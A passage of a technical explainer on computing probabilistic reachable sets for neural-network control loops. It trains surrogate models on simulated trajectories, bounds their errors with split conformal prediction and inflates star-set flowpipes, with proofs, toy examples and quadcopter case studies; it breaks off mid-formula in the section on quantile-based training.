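# Inflating learned reachable sets with conformal prediction for neural control loops

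## Neural control loops, reachable sets and conformal prediction

A neural control loop is a dynamical system whose control input comes from a neural network. At each step, the network takes the measured state or a camera image as input and outputs a command, such as thrust or steering, that moves the system. Common test cases include cruise controllers, docking spacecraft and drones. Reachability analysis tries to enclose every state that the loop can reach from a given set of starting states within a given time. If the enclosure for a drone stays clear of the ground, the drone will not hit the ground within that time.

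A neural network in the loop makes that enclosure hard to compute from equations, and sometimes the equations aren't available. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) work from simulations instead. They train a simpler model, the surrogate, on sampled runs, compute the set of states it can reach, and widen that set by an error bound calculated from fresh runs. The bound comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. The widened set contains the system's trajectory with a chosen probability, such as 99%, whereas classical methods aim for certainty.

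### The loop and its flowpipe

Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, …, K, and K is the horizon. At each step the system has a state sₖ with n components. The network π computes the input from the state, the physics f carries the state forward, and noise vₖ disturbs it:

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, π(sₖ), vₖ).

The first state s₀ lies somewhere in the initial set. A trajectory is the sequence of all states from s₀ to the horizon.

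One of the test cases of Hashemi and colleagues is a quadcopter that hovers under a neural controller. Its state has n = 12 components: three for position, three for velocity, three for the roll, pitch and yaw angles, and three for the rates of rotation. At the start, each position and velocity component lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the other six are zero. A run lasts K = 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Gaussian noise enters all twelve equations, and the equations are thoroughly nonlinear. The one for altitude, for example, is

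ẋ₃ = sin(x₈)x₄ − sin(x₇)cos(x₈)x₅ − cos(x₇)cos(x₈)x₆ + v₃,

where x₄ to x₆ are velocities, x₇ is the roll angle and x₈ the pitch angle. With 51 states of 12 numbers each, a trajectory of this quadcopter is a vector of 612 numbers.

The flowpipe is the sequence of reachable sets over all K steps, treated as one region in the space of those long vectors. A trajectory is outside the flowpipe if it leaves the reachable set at even one step. Plots show the region only one or two coordinates at a time. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, warn that a trajectory inside every plotted bound may still lie outside the region.

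The classical way to compute a flowpipe is set propagation, which pushes the whole initial set through the controller and the physics one step at a time and encloses each result in a shape that a computer can store. The method is sound, meaning that it leaves out no reachable state, but every enclosure also includes some unreachable states, which are carried into the next step. For example, if we rotate a square by 45 degrees and draw the smallest upright square around it, the side grows by a factor of √2. After ten such steps, the side is 32 times as long as that of the true square. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) lists this build-up over many steps as an open problem. Splitting the initial set into small pieces tightens the result but requires a separate computation for each piece. Set propagation also needs f in symbolic form,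 which is not available from a simulator full of look-up tables and proprietary code. Such a simulator can still produce trajectories, and a surrogate can learn from those.

Sound tools have become quite capable where the equations are available, but their performance is uneven. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition of four tools on twelve benchmarks. One benchmark uses the same quadcopter without noise and with an initial set twice as wide (±0.4). Tools must prove that the altitude settles between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. CORA did this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach was too imprecise for the full problem and succeeded only on an initial set of ±0.004. Another benchmark is a cart that balances a pole, with a control step every 0.02 seconds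 for 10 seconds. Most tools failed on it, and CORA succeeded only after the initial set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency of control steps caused the difficulty. None of the controllers in the competition has more than a thousand neurons.

### From past errors to a bound on the next one

A surrogate for the quadcopter will have some error on every flight, and the distribution of that error is unknown. The calibration set consists of L newly simulated trajectories that were not used in training. Each trajectory gets a nonconformity score, a single number that measures how badly the surrogate predicted it, such as the largest altitude error over the 50 steps. The aim is to find a threshold q such that the next trajectory's score is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the miss probability that the user will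 accept.

The data must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. The cards in a shuffled deck, for example, are exchangeable even though each card that turns up changes the odds for the next. If the trajectories are exchangeable, so are their scores, which *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves as a lemma. The surrogate must not be trained on the calibration set, because it would fit those trajectories unusually well and their scores would be too small, so they would no longer be exchangeable with the score of the next trajectory.

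Now put the L calibration scores and the new score, L + 1 numbers in all, in ascending order, and assume for the moment that no two are equal. Exchangeability means that the new score has, in the words of *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), "no special status amongst the calibration data". It is as likely to come first as last or anywhere between, so each of the L + 1 ranks has probability 1/(L + 1). Let

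p = ⌈(L + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The new score then has rank p or lower with probability p/(L + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.

So far the ordered list includes the new score, which nobody has yet at the time of calibration. Take q to be the p-th smallest of the L calibration scores alone. If the new score is below q, at most p − 1 calibration scores are smaller than it, so its rank is at most p. If it is above q, at least p calibration scores are smaller, and its rank is at least p + 1. "Rank at most p" and "new score at most q" are therefore the same event, and

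P(new score ≤ q) = p/(L + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey for control engineers by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), gives the proof with ties, which can only raise the coverage probability. For continuous scores, this probability is also at most 1 − ε + 1/(L + 1), so it exceeds 1 − ε by very little when L is large.

With L = 19 and ε = 0.1, (L + 1)(1 − ε) = 18, so q is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, or the second largest. The new score exceeds q only if it ranks 19th or 20th among all 20 scores, which has probability 2/20 = 0.1. The "+ 1" matters in small samples. With L = 20, the rule gives ⌈18.9⌉ = 19. Taking 90% of 20 would give the 18th smallest score instead, and the new score would fall at or below it with probability only 18/21, about 86%. With L = 5, the rule gives ⌈5.4⌉ = 6, but there are only five scores, so none is large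 enough and q is infinite.

The argument holds for any surrogate, however inaccurate. A poor surrogate has large errors, which make q large and the region wide, but the coverage probability is still at least 1 − ε. This probability is marginal, meaning that it is averaged over the draws of both the calibration set and the new trajectory.

The version described here is called split conformal prediction because it splits the data into a training part and a calibration part. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both purposes but has to retrain the predictor for every candidate output. This would be slow for the quadcopter surrogate of Hashemi and colleagues, which took 2 hours and 25 minutes to train once.

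### Why the unit is a whole trajectory

The states within one flight are not exchangeable, because their distribution changes over time and neighbouring states depend on each other. For example, a drone that climbs from altitude 0 to altitude 1 is low early and high late, so shuffling the time steps would produce a flight that no drone makes. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka, 2026) gives the same two reasons why exchangeability typically fails in data from dynamical systems.

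Whole flights, by contrast, are independent draws from one distribution, because each simulation uses new noise and draws a new initial state from the same distribution over the initial set. Each flight is a vector of 612 numbers, and flights remain independent of each other however strongly the numbers within a vector depend on one another. Hashemi and colleagues base their use of conformal prediction on this observation. It also holds for systems with memory, where the next state depends on more than the current one, and for systems without noise, where all the randomness comes from the initial state.

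This way of counting requires a lot of data. The calibration set for the quadcopter holds about two million states, but L is only 40,000 because the states come from 40,000 flights. Cutting one very long flight into 40,000 pieces would not, in general, be a valid substitute. The claim also depends on the distribution over the initial set. If an engineer calibrates on starting states spread evenly over the set but the real drone nearly always starts in one corner, the next flight does not come from the distribution that produced the scores, and the rank argument no longer applies.

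### Adding a set of errors to a set of predictions

The threshold q bounds an error, but the user wants a region for the trajectory. Taking the Minkowski sum of the set of possible predictions and the set of errors that q allows gives such a region. The Minkowski sum of two sets A and B, written A ⊕ B, is the set of all points a + b with a in A and b in B. If B is centred on the origin, A ⊕ B is the region that B covers as its centre moves over every point of A.

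The simplest sets for this purpose are boxes, which consist of one interval per coordinate. Boxes add interval by interval:

([0, 2] × [0, 1]) ⊕ ([−0.5, 0.5] × [−0.1, 0.1]) = [−0.5, 2.5] × [−0.1, 1.1].

A zonotope can have slanted sides. It has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ, its generators, and it contains every point

c + μ₁g₁ + … + μₘgₘ, with each μ between −1 and 1.

The formula printed in Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh omits the sum over the generators, which matters to anyone implementing it. A box is a zonotope whose generators point along the axes. The sum of two zonotopes is a zonotope whose centre is the sum of their centres and whose generators are those of both.

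For a two-dimensional example, let A be centred at the origin with generators (2, 1) and (1, 2). It is a parallelogram with corners at (3, 3), (1, −1), (−3, −3) and (−1, 1), and its area is 12. Let B be the box [−1, 1] × [−0.5, 0.5], with generators (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) and area 2. The sum of A and B has all four generators and is an octagon. A is 6 wide and 6 high, and B is 2 wide and 1 high. Widths and heights add, so the octagon is 8 wide and 7 high, but its area is 32, compared with 12 for A alone. A modest set of errors can thus greatly increase a region's volume while the range of each coordinate looks almost as tight as before, and with 612 coordinates the effect can be far stronger.

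Zonotopes also solve the problem of the growing square described above. Rotating a zonotope's centre and generators gives the rotated set exactly, without an enclosing box that would add spurious states. The same holds for any linear map. Nonlinear dynamics and the kinks in a neural network still require approximations.

### Where the method comes from

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, and the standard reference is the 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. The fact about ranks is also the basis of non-parametric rank tests in statistics, and *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) reviews the two side by side. An early use in the verification of control systems was neural predictive monitoring, which Luca Bortolussi and colleagues introduced in 2019. A neural network learns from the output of a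 model checker, a program that decides reachability exhaustively, and then predicts for any state whether the system can get from it into an unsafe one. A companion paper, *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2019), used conformal prediction to reject doubtful answers. With well-chosen cut-offs, this method caught 43 of the network's 44 errors on 30,000 test states.

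Surrogates with conformal error bounds came next, for requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the altitude stays below 2 for the next five seconds". Each trajectory has a robustness value for such a requirement, which is positive if the trajectory meets it and negative if it does not. The size of the value is the margin. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a surrogate to predict the robustness from the system's parameters and put a conformal interval around the prediction. If the interval is wholly positive, the method counts the parameter region as safe. If the interval contains zero, the result is inconclusive, and the method splits the region and tries again on the parts. The same five people published the conference version in 2022, with Qin as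 first author.

Robustness is one number per run, whereas the quadcopter's flowpipe has to bound 600 predicted numbers at once. In 2023, Hashemi and colleagues used one surrogate for the full state and applied the conformal step to its errors. They rejected training a separate surrogate for each state variable and repeating the robustness method, because that ignores the correlations between the variables and makes the result too conservative.

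## The procedure from sampled trajectories to an inflated flowpipe

The method of Hashemi and colleagues requires a simulator of the loop, a distribution over the initial set (usually uniform) and a miss probability ε. It has seven steps.

1. Sample trajectories. Draw initial states independently from the distribution and simulate K steps from each, with new noise every time.
2. Split the trajectories into a training set and a calibration set of L trajectories.
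3. Train the surrogate F on the training set. F is a deterministic function, here a neural network. It takes an initial state s₀ and returns a prediction of the nK numbers that follow, n for each of the K steps.
4. Compute the surrogate flowpipe X̄. This set must contain F(s₀) for every s₀ in the initial set, including all the states that nobody sampled.
5. Score the calibration trajectories. Run F from the start of each one and subtract the prediction from the true trajectory, which leaves nK prediction errors eⱼ. Then reduce them to a single score, for example the largest error relative to its usual size, max |eⱼ|/wⱼ. The error scales wⱼ can come from the training set.
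6. Take the threshold q, the p-th smallest of the L scores, with p = ⌈(L + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as before.
7. Inflate. The errors with a score of at most q form a box E, which reaches from −qwⱼ to qwⱼ in component j. The final region is X = X̄ ⊕ E.

F and the error scales must be final before step 5. Retraining F after looking at the scores requires a new calibration set. Step 4 uses no calibration data, so it can run at any time after training. The miss probability ε is used only in step 6, so computing a region for another ε only requires choosing a different score and redoing the sum.

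### Why the region contains the trajectory

By the theorem behind step 7, if X̄ contains F(s₀) for every s₀ in the initial set, and E contains the prediction error of a new trajectory with probability at least 1 − ε, then X̄ ⊕ E contains that trajectory with probability at least 1 − ε.

For the proof, let σ be the new trajectory and s₀ its start. By the definition of the prediction error e,

σ = F(s₀) + e.

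The prediction F(s₀) certainly lies in X̄, because step 4 covers the whole initial set. The error e lies in E exactly when the new score is at most q, which has probability at least 1 − ε by the rank argument. Whenever e lies in E, σ is the sum of a point of X̄ and a point of E, and so it belongs to X̄ ⊕ E. Hence

P(σ ∈ X̄ ⊕ E) ≥ P(e ∈ E) ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof allows the surrogate's error to depend on the initial state, which matters because a surrogate usually predicts trajectories from some parts of the initial set more accurately than from others.

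Hashemi and colleagues proved the theorem in 2023 for a box with a separate threshold for each component. Their qⱼ is the ⌈(L + 1)(1 − ε′)⌉-th smallest calibration error in component j, and E extends from −qⱼ to qⱼ in that component. The region contains the trajectory with probability at least 1 − nKε′, where the factor nK comes from a union bound over the components. Their vectors also include the initial state, which is not inflated because the surrogate copies it exactly. Their 2024 paper instead uses the single score of step 5, which removes the factor nK.

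### A toy case

In this example, the system has one state component and two time steps, and the initial set is [1, 2]. From an initial state s, the surrogate predicts a state of 0.8s after one step and 0.64s after two. The error scales for these steps are 0.05 and 0.08.

Suppose a calibration trajectory starts at 1.4 and goes to 1.17 and then 0.85. The surrogate predicts 1.12 and 0.896, so the errors are 0.05 and −0.046. Dividing their absolute values by the error scales gives 1 and 0.575, and the score is the larger number, 1. Suppose the threshold computed from all calibration scores is q = 1.5.

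The predictions range over [0.8, 1.6] at the first step and [0.64, 1.28] at the second. The box E reaches 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 to either side of zero at the first step and 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.12 at the second. Adding the intervals gives

[0.725, 1.675] and [0.52, 1.40].

These two intervals are only projections of the region. Both predictions depend on the same s, so the surrogate flowpipe is a line segment from (0.8, 0.64) to (1.6, 1.28). The inflated region is a hexagon around that segment with an area of 0.324, while the rectangle with the two intervals as its sides has an area of 0.836. For example, the point (0.75, 1.35) is inside both intervals but outside the hexagon, because its first coordinate is consistent only with a start near 1 and its second only with a start near 2. A correct membership test must therefore check whether a single s is consistent with all the steps together, which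 is a small linear program.

A trajectory can also lie in the region even if its score is above q. Suppose a trajectory starts at 1.5 and goes to 1.3 and then 1.04. The surrogate predicts 1.2 and 0.96, so the score is 0.1/0.05 = 2. But 1.3 and 1.04 are the surrogate's predictions from 1.625, so the trajectory is in the hexagon. This is why set coverage, the share of new trajectories inside the region, is at least as large as score coverage, the share with a score of at most q. If the region included the start as a third coordinate, as in the 2023 theorem, this trajectory would be outside, because 1.3 and 1.04 are too far from the surrogate's predictions for a start of 1.5.

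### Computing the surrogate flowpipe with star sets

Step 4 needs an enclosure that contains every prediction of the surrogate, whose range is obvious in the toy case but not for a neural network. Hashemi and colleagues use networks with the ReLU activation function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space, and there are good tools for tracking those pieces. The group chose the toolbox NNV, described in the tool paper *NNV* (2020).

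NNV represents sets as stars. Like a zonotope, a star has a centre c and a list of vectors v₁, …, vₘ, but its coefficients μ can satisfy any list of linear inequalities. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain why this suits ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. A layer first applies a linear map with an offset, Wx + b. The star's centre becomes Wc + b, each vector vᵢ becomes Wvᵢ, and the inequalities stay the same. The ReLU then requires cutting the set where a coordinate changes sign, and each cut adds only one inequality on μ. Cutting a zonotope this way generally produces pieces that are not zonotopes.

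As an example, one neuron computes max(0, 2s − 3) for s in [1, 2]. The initial set is a star with centre 1.5, one vector 0.5, and the constraint −1 ≤ μ ≤ 1. The linear part 2s − 3 moves the centre to 2 × 1.5 − 3 = 0 and stretches the vector to 1, so the input x of the ReLU equals μ and ranges from −1 to 1.

The exact method splits the star at x = 0. Where μ ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and the output ranges from 0 to 1. Where μ ≤ 0, the output is 0. Later layers have to process both resulting stars. In the worst case, N neurons produce 2ᴺ stars.

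The faster method keeps a single star. It adds a new variable y for the neuron's output and encloses the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. If x runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the triangle consists of the points with

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Here the last inequality is y ≤ (x + 1)/2, and the corners are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. The inequalities to implement are those in the text of Tran and colleagues, since their pseudo-code gives a different constant for the last one. Both methods first compute l and u by linear programming, because neurons whose input cannot change sign need neither a split nor a triangle.

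The triangle doesn't widen the output range of a single neuron, which is [0, 1] either way, but it loses precision when several neurons are combined. Suppose we add a second neuron, max(0, 2s − 3.5), and the network outputs the first neuron minus twice the second. The true output is 0 up to s = 1.5, rises to 0.5 at s = 1.75 and falls back to 0 at s = 2. The exact method finds the range [0, 0.5] with three stars. With triangles, each neuron can take the worst value in its own triangle, so the computed range is [−0.5, 0.75], which is two and a half times as wide.

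Partitioning the initial set fixes much of this. If we cut it at s = 1.5 and treat the halves separately, both neurons are constantly zero on the left half. On the right half, only the second neuron still needs a triangle, and the union of the two results is [0, 0.5] again. The parts are independent, so they can run on separate processors. In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues used 64 parts for the quadcopter, the number we get by halving each of its six uncertain components. All 64 took 160 seconds without parallel computing. For a system with two state components, they used 400 parts, which took 23 seconds. But the number of parts multiplies with every component we split. Halving an initial set in 27 directions would give 134 million parts.

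Whether the exact method is practical depends on how many neurons actually switch within the initial set. Tran and colleagues tested both methods on networks for aircraft collision avoidance with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The worst case for 300 neurons is about 10⁹⁰ stars, but one of the exact reachable sets had 421. Computing and checking that set took 790 seconds on one processor core and 31 seconds on 90 cores. The triangle method took 7.5 seconds on one core. The exact method proved safety in all 17 safety checks, the triangle method in 14, and a zonotope method in 5, though the zonotope method took only about a tenth of a second per check. On image classifiers with 784 inputs, the exact method exceeded a one-hour limit for every network with 250 neurons or more.

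*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a third option in NNV, the relaxed star, which encloses the triangle method's result in an even larger set. All three options are sound, so they satisfy the theorem's premise about X̄. If the result is a union of stars, we can inflate each star separately, because the Minkowski sum of a union with E is the union of the individual sums. Each inflated star is still a star when E is a box.

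### Three sources of width

In each coordinate, the widths of X̄ and E add, so the width of the final interval is the sum of the true range of the surrogate's predictions, the excess from over-approximation, and the inflation, 2qwⱼ. In the toy case, the first step has a true range of 0.8, no excess, and an inflation of 0.15, so the final width is 0.95. If a coarse set computation had returned [0.78, 1.63] instead of [0.8, 1.6], the excess would be 0.05 and the final width 1.00.

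If a region is too wide, an engineer can measure the excess and the inflation separately. Running F from many random starts approximates its true range, and the difference between that range and X̄ is roughly the excess. The exact method or a finer partition reduces this excess. The inflation follows directly from q and the error scales.

Better training can shrink the inflation only up to a point. F is deterministic and takes only the initial state as input, so all the system's noise becomes part of the prediction error. In the cruise-control study below, the noise on the lead car's position has standard deviation 1 and acts for 0.1 seconds per step. Over 50 independent steps it accumulates to a standard deviation of 0.1 × √50 ≈ 0.7, and no surrogate can predict this noise from the initial state.

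Improving accuracy can also increase over-approximation, since a larger network may fit better but is harder to propagate sets through. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports that, for networks that label every pixel of an image, a small ReLU surrogate may fit poorly, which makes the sets correct but conservative, and the set computation often runs out of memory in NNV.

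### The 2023 case studies

Hashemi and colleagues tried the method on three systems: a car with an adaptive cruise controller following a lead car, the quadcopter described earlier, and Laub-Loomis, a benchmark of seven coupled equations with no controller and no noise. They included Laub-Loomis to compare the method with CORA, which they say handles only deterministic systems with known equations.

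| | Cruise control | Quadcopter | Laub-Loomis |
|---|---|---|---|
| State components | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| Time steps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 200 of 0.01 s |
| Calibration trajectories | 40,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Hidden layers of the surrogate | 3 of 32 neurons | 3 of 20 neurons | 3 of 20 neurons |
| Star method | exact | exact | triangles |
| Training | 2 h | 2 h 25 min | 2 h 30 min |
| Simulating the calibration set | 122 s | 273 s | 19 min |
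| Conformal step | 2.7–3.4 s | 2.4–3.6 s | 68–92 s |
| Flowpipe and inflation | 9.1–10.7 s | 6.9–7.6 s | 50–94 s |

The ranges in the last two rows cover ten values of ε from 0.01 to 0.1. Training takes nearly all the time. The set computation takes seconds on the two control loops, even though the surrogates are large. Each network predicts only one step, and the method chains copies of it over the whole horizon, which gives the quadcopter surrogate 3,000 hidden neurons. Since the exact method took about seven seconds on this chain, few of these neurons can have switched within the initial set. The Laub-Loomis chain has 12,000 neurons, and Hashemi and colleagues chose the triangle method there because of the long horizon.

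The evidence on tightness comes from plots. For the two control loops, Hashemi and colleagues simulated another 100,000 trajectories and plotted their extremes inside the bounds for ε = 0.01. For the quadcopter, however, 40,000 calibration trajectories are too few for the theorem to apply at that ε. For Laub-Loomis, they plotted their bounds with CORA's enclosure and 100 random trajectories, but gave neither run times for CORA nor widths for either method. CORA also had the equations and enclosed every trajectory, whereas the surrogate method had only samples and aimed to cover 99% of trajectories.

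The method started with these studies and has since been applied to much larger problems. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) analyze a 27-dimensional model of a car's powertrain over 4,000 time steps. They replace the single surrogate with many small ones and compute a separate star set for each time step, each taking an average of 0.064 seconds with the triangle method. The conformal step took 142 seconds. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines a learned model, set propagation and conformal bounds while training the controller. A second network learns to approximate the conformal intervals so that gradient-based training can improve safety along with reward.

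### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − ε, one new trajectory whose start and noise come from the same distribution as the calibration set stays in the region at all K steps. If the region does not touch an unsafe set, the probability that the trajectory is in that set at any of those steps is at most ε. If the region touches the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come from over-approximation or inflation. The guarantee does not cover the time between steps, which is a tenth of a second for the quadcopter.

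All this holds even for a very poor surrogate. In the toy case, a surrogate that ignored the start and always predicted 1.2 and 0.96 would produce a single point as its flowpipe, and the inflation would have to cover the entire spread of the trajectories. The region would be a rectangle, which, unlike the hexagon, would not show which values at the first step go with which values at the second.

ε applies to a single flight, so the probability that at least one flight in a fleet or a long series leaves the region can be much higher. If a region contains exactly 99% of trajectories, the probability that 100 independent flights all stay inside is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

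The guarantee also does not hold for every initial state. Suppose a controller crashes the drone from 0.5% of starts. About 200 of 40,000 calibration trajectories will then end in crashes, and these will have very high scores if the surrogate predicts normal flight. At ε = 0.01, 399 scores lie above the threshold. All the crashes can be among them, so the final region may stay clear of the ground. The region would still be valid, because 99% of flights stay inside it. An engineer should therefore look at the trajectories above the threshold before reporting the region.

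Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study this gap between covering probability and covering states. A region can contain nearly all the probability and still miss states that are far from it. They ask how many sampled endpoints are needed to estimate a reachable set to within a distance r everywhere. Without further assumptions, no number of samples is enough. They assume that the initial set has no thin spikes, that the sampling density on it stays above some positive constant, and that nearby trajectories separate at a rate of at most λ. Over a time T, the number of samples needed in the worst case then grows like (e^(λT)/r)ⁿ, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for every estimator that uses only independent endpoint samples.

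At the rate the error fell in their simulations of a robot arm, halving it would take about 12 times as many samples for an arm with two links and four state components, and about 65 times as many for one with four links and eight components. Choosing the starting states adversarially, to seek out the edges of the reachable set, lowered these factors to about 7 and 23.

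## Training the surrogate and what its accuracy changes

When new trajectories come from the same distribution as the calibration set, a more accurate surrogate makes the region smaller but does not strengthen the guarantee. The region can shrink only so far, because part of the prediction error comes from noise.

### Noise and model error

Let m(s₀) be the average of all trajectories that start at s₀. The prediction error is then

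e = [σ − m(s₀)] + [m(s₀) − F(s₀)].

The difference σ − m(s₀) is noise, and it is the same for every surrogate because F takes only s₀ as input. The model error is m(s₀) − F(s₀), which more data or a better network can reduce. The noise has mean zero for every s₀, so it is uncorrelated with the model error, and their variances add in each component.

If the noise and the model error are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, the inflation in a single component is proportional to √(noise² + model error²), where both terms are standard deviations. The table uses a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the value Hashemi and colleagues chose in 2024 for the noise on the quadcopter's position and velocity.

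| Model error | Total error | Inflation compared with a perfect surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 124% wider |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 41% wider |
| 0.025 | 0.056 | 12% wider |
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 2% wider |

Halving the model error from 0.10 to 0.05 narrows the inflation by 37%. Halving the error from 0.01 to 0.005 narrows the inflation by only 1.5%, which would hardly justify another two hours of training.

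An engineer with a simulator can measure both the noise level and the model error by simulating 100 runs from one initial state, with new noise each time. The spread of the runs gives the noise level, and the gap between their average and F(s₀) gives the model error at that state. With a noise level of 0.05, the average is accurate to about 0.05/√100 = 0.005. The check needs repeating at several initial states, because the model error varies across the initial set.

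In one of the 2024 experiments, a surrogate that returned the same average trajectory for every start would have done nearly as well as a perfect one. The system was a time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, which is unstable and has two state components. All starts lay in a square with sides of 0.005, so each coordinate of the start had a standard deviation of 0.0014. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Even multiplied by the time step of 0.02 seconds, this is 0.002, so the noise outweighs the differences between starts after a single step.

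Noise and model error also accumulate differently over time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this for linear systems in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*. For a system with one component, sₖ₊₁ = a·sₖ + wₖ, the noise after k steps is the sum of all past disturbances wᵢ, each multiplied by *a* at every later step. The model error is the same sum with the surrogate's one-step errors in place of the disturbances.

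If a = 1, noise of 0.05 per step grows to 0.05 × √50 ≈ 0.35 after 50 steps, because independent disturbances partly cancel. A model error of 0.007 per step reaches the same size if it always has the same sign, since nothing cancels. A surrogate that looks seven times as accurate as the noise over one step may therefore have an error at least as large as the noise at the horizon. If a = 0.8, the loop damps old errors, so the accumulated noise never exceeds 0.083 and the accumulated model error never exceeds 0.035. Noise and model error should therefore be compared at the step where the region has to be tight.

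### Iterated, direct and segmented surrogates

The 2023 case studies use an iterated surrogate, a one-step network applied repeatedly. Each time step is a training example, so a 50-step trajectory supplies 50 examples. The same network works for any horizon.

Its weakness is that each prediction becomes the input of the next. Suppose the network errs by at most δ per step, and a gap between two states grows by a factor of at most L in one step. The error after K steps is then at most

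δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹) = δ(Lᴷ − 1)/(L − 1).

With L = 1.1 and K = 50, this bound is 1,164δ. With L = 0.9, it is just under 10δ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth rate and credits it to a 2018 analysis by Asadi and colleagues. The bound is a worst case, but *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) reports that multiplicative growth is commonly observed.

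Even when the surrogate is iterated, its reachable set can be inflated just once, by calibrating the accumulated error and adding a single error box. One could instead calibrate the one-step error and add a box at every step, but this allows for the worst disturbance in the same direction each time. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on a linear system with five state components and five time steps. Adding a box at every step made the volume of the region at the last step 11 times as large.

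A direct surrogate is one network that takes s₀ and returns all nK numbers at once, which avoids compounding errors from step to step. It is harder to learn because the last state depends on s₀ in a more complicated way than the next state does. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) describes this trade-off and an intermediate option, which trains the one-step network on its errors over many steps. This penalises mistakes that build up and adds no parameters. However, if the next measurement depends on more than the current one, as in a loop with hidden memory, a one-step model is misspecified, and more data cannot correct that.

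Hashemi and colleagues switched to a direct surrogate in 2024. Their quadcopter task had 100 time steps, which meant predicting 1,200 numbers, and they considered it impractical to train a network with that many outputs. Instead, they trained the network to predict every second step and interpolated the steps in between, which works for smooth trajectories. Interpolation is a linear map, so they merged it into the last layer, which left a ReLU network that NNV could still analyse.

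Hashemi and colleagues divided the trajectory into segments in their 2025 method, PCA-DDReach, and trained a separate small network for each segment. Every network takes the initial state s₀ as input rather than another network's output, so errors do not compound. The team repeated the 2024 quadcopter task with one network per time step.

| | One direct network (2024) | 100 segment networks (2025) |
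|---|---|---|
| Trained outputs | 600 | 12 per network |
| Training trajectories | 40,000 | 42,000 |
| Training time | 124 min | 39.6 s per network on average, with 18 parallel workers |
| Star method | triangles, initial set in 64 parts | exact, initial set in one piece |
| Set computation | 160 s | 1.43 s per network, 143 s in total |
| Calibration trajectories | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The training times can't be compared directly. An average of 39.6 seconds per network adds up to 66 minutes for 100 networks, but if that average was measured while 18 networks trained at once, the whole job takes about four minutes. The set computations took about equally long, but the 2025 result has no excess from triangle approximations. The exact method is practical because each segment network has only 24 hidden neurons. Plots in the 2025 paper show narrower bounds than in 2024, but the new method also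 measures errors along rotated axes, so we can't tell from the plots how much of the improvement comes from the segments.

Segmentation also has a drawback. Hashemi and colleagues join the star sets of the segments by giving each one its own coefficients, so the joined set no longer encodes that all segments start from the same s₀. In the toy case of the previous section, the final region would be the rectangle instead of the hexagon, with more than twice the area. This matters for requirements that link several time steps, such as a limit on how far the drone may climb between two of them, but not for requirements on each step separately, such as staying above the ground.

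Segments help most over long horizons. In a second quadcopter task, Hashemi and colleagues sampled a five-second flight 1,000 times per second and analysed steps 500 to 5,000. They trained 451 networks, one for every tenth step, and formed the networks in between as weighted averages of their neighbours. The exact method took an average of 0.03 seconds per step, or a little over two minutes in total.

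### Training for the quantile

The inflation depends on a high quantile of the scores, but the usual training loss, mean squared error, is an average over all trajectories. Suppose one surrogate has an error of 0.1 on every trajectory, and another has an error of 0.05 on 94% of them and 0.35 on the other 6%. The second has a lower mean squared error, 0.0097 against 0.0100, but at ε = 0.05 it needs an inflation of 0.35 instead of 0.1. Minimising the average can thus leave a heavy tail of a few trajectories with very large errors, and this tail determines the quantile.

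Hashemi and colleagues therefore train for the quantile itself. Let Rᵢ be the score of training trajectory i, that is, its largest error relative to the error scales wⱼ. The number t is an estimate of the threshold, and training adjusts it together with the network and the scales. The loss is cL₁ + L₂, where c is a large constant and

L₁ = Σᵢ [(1 − ε) max(0, Rᵢ − t) + ε max(0, t − Rᵢ)],

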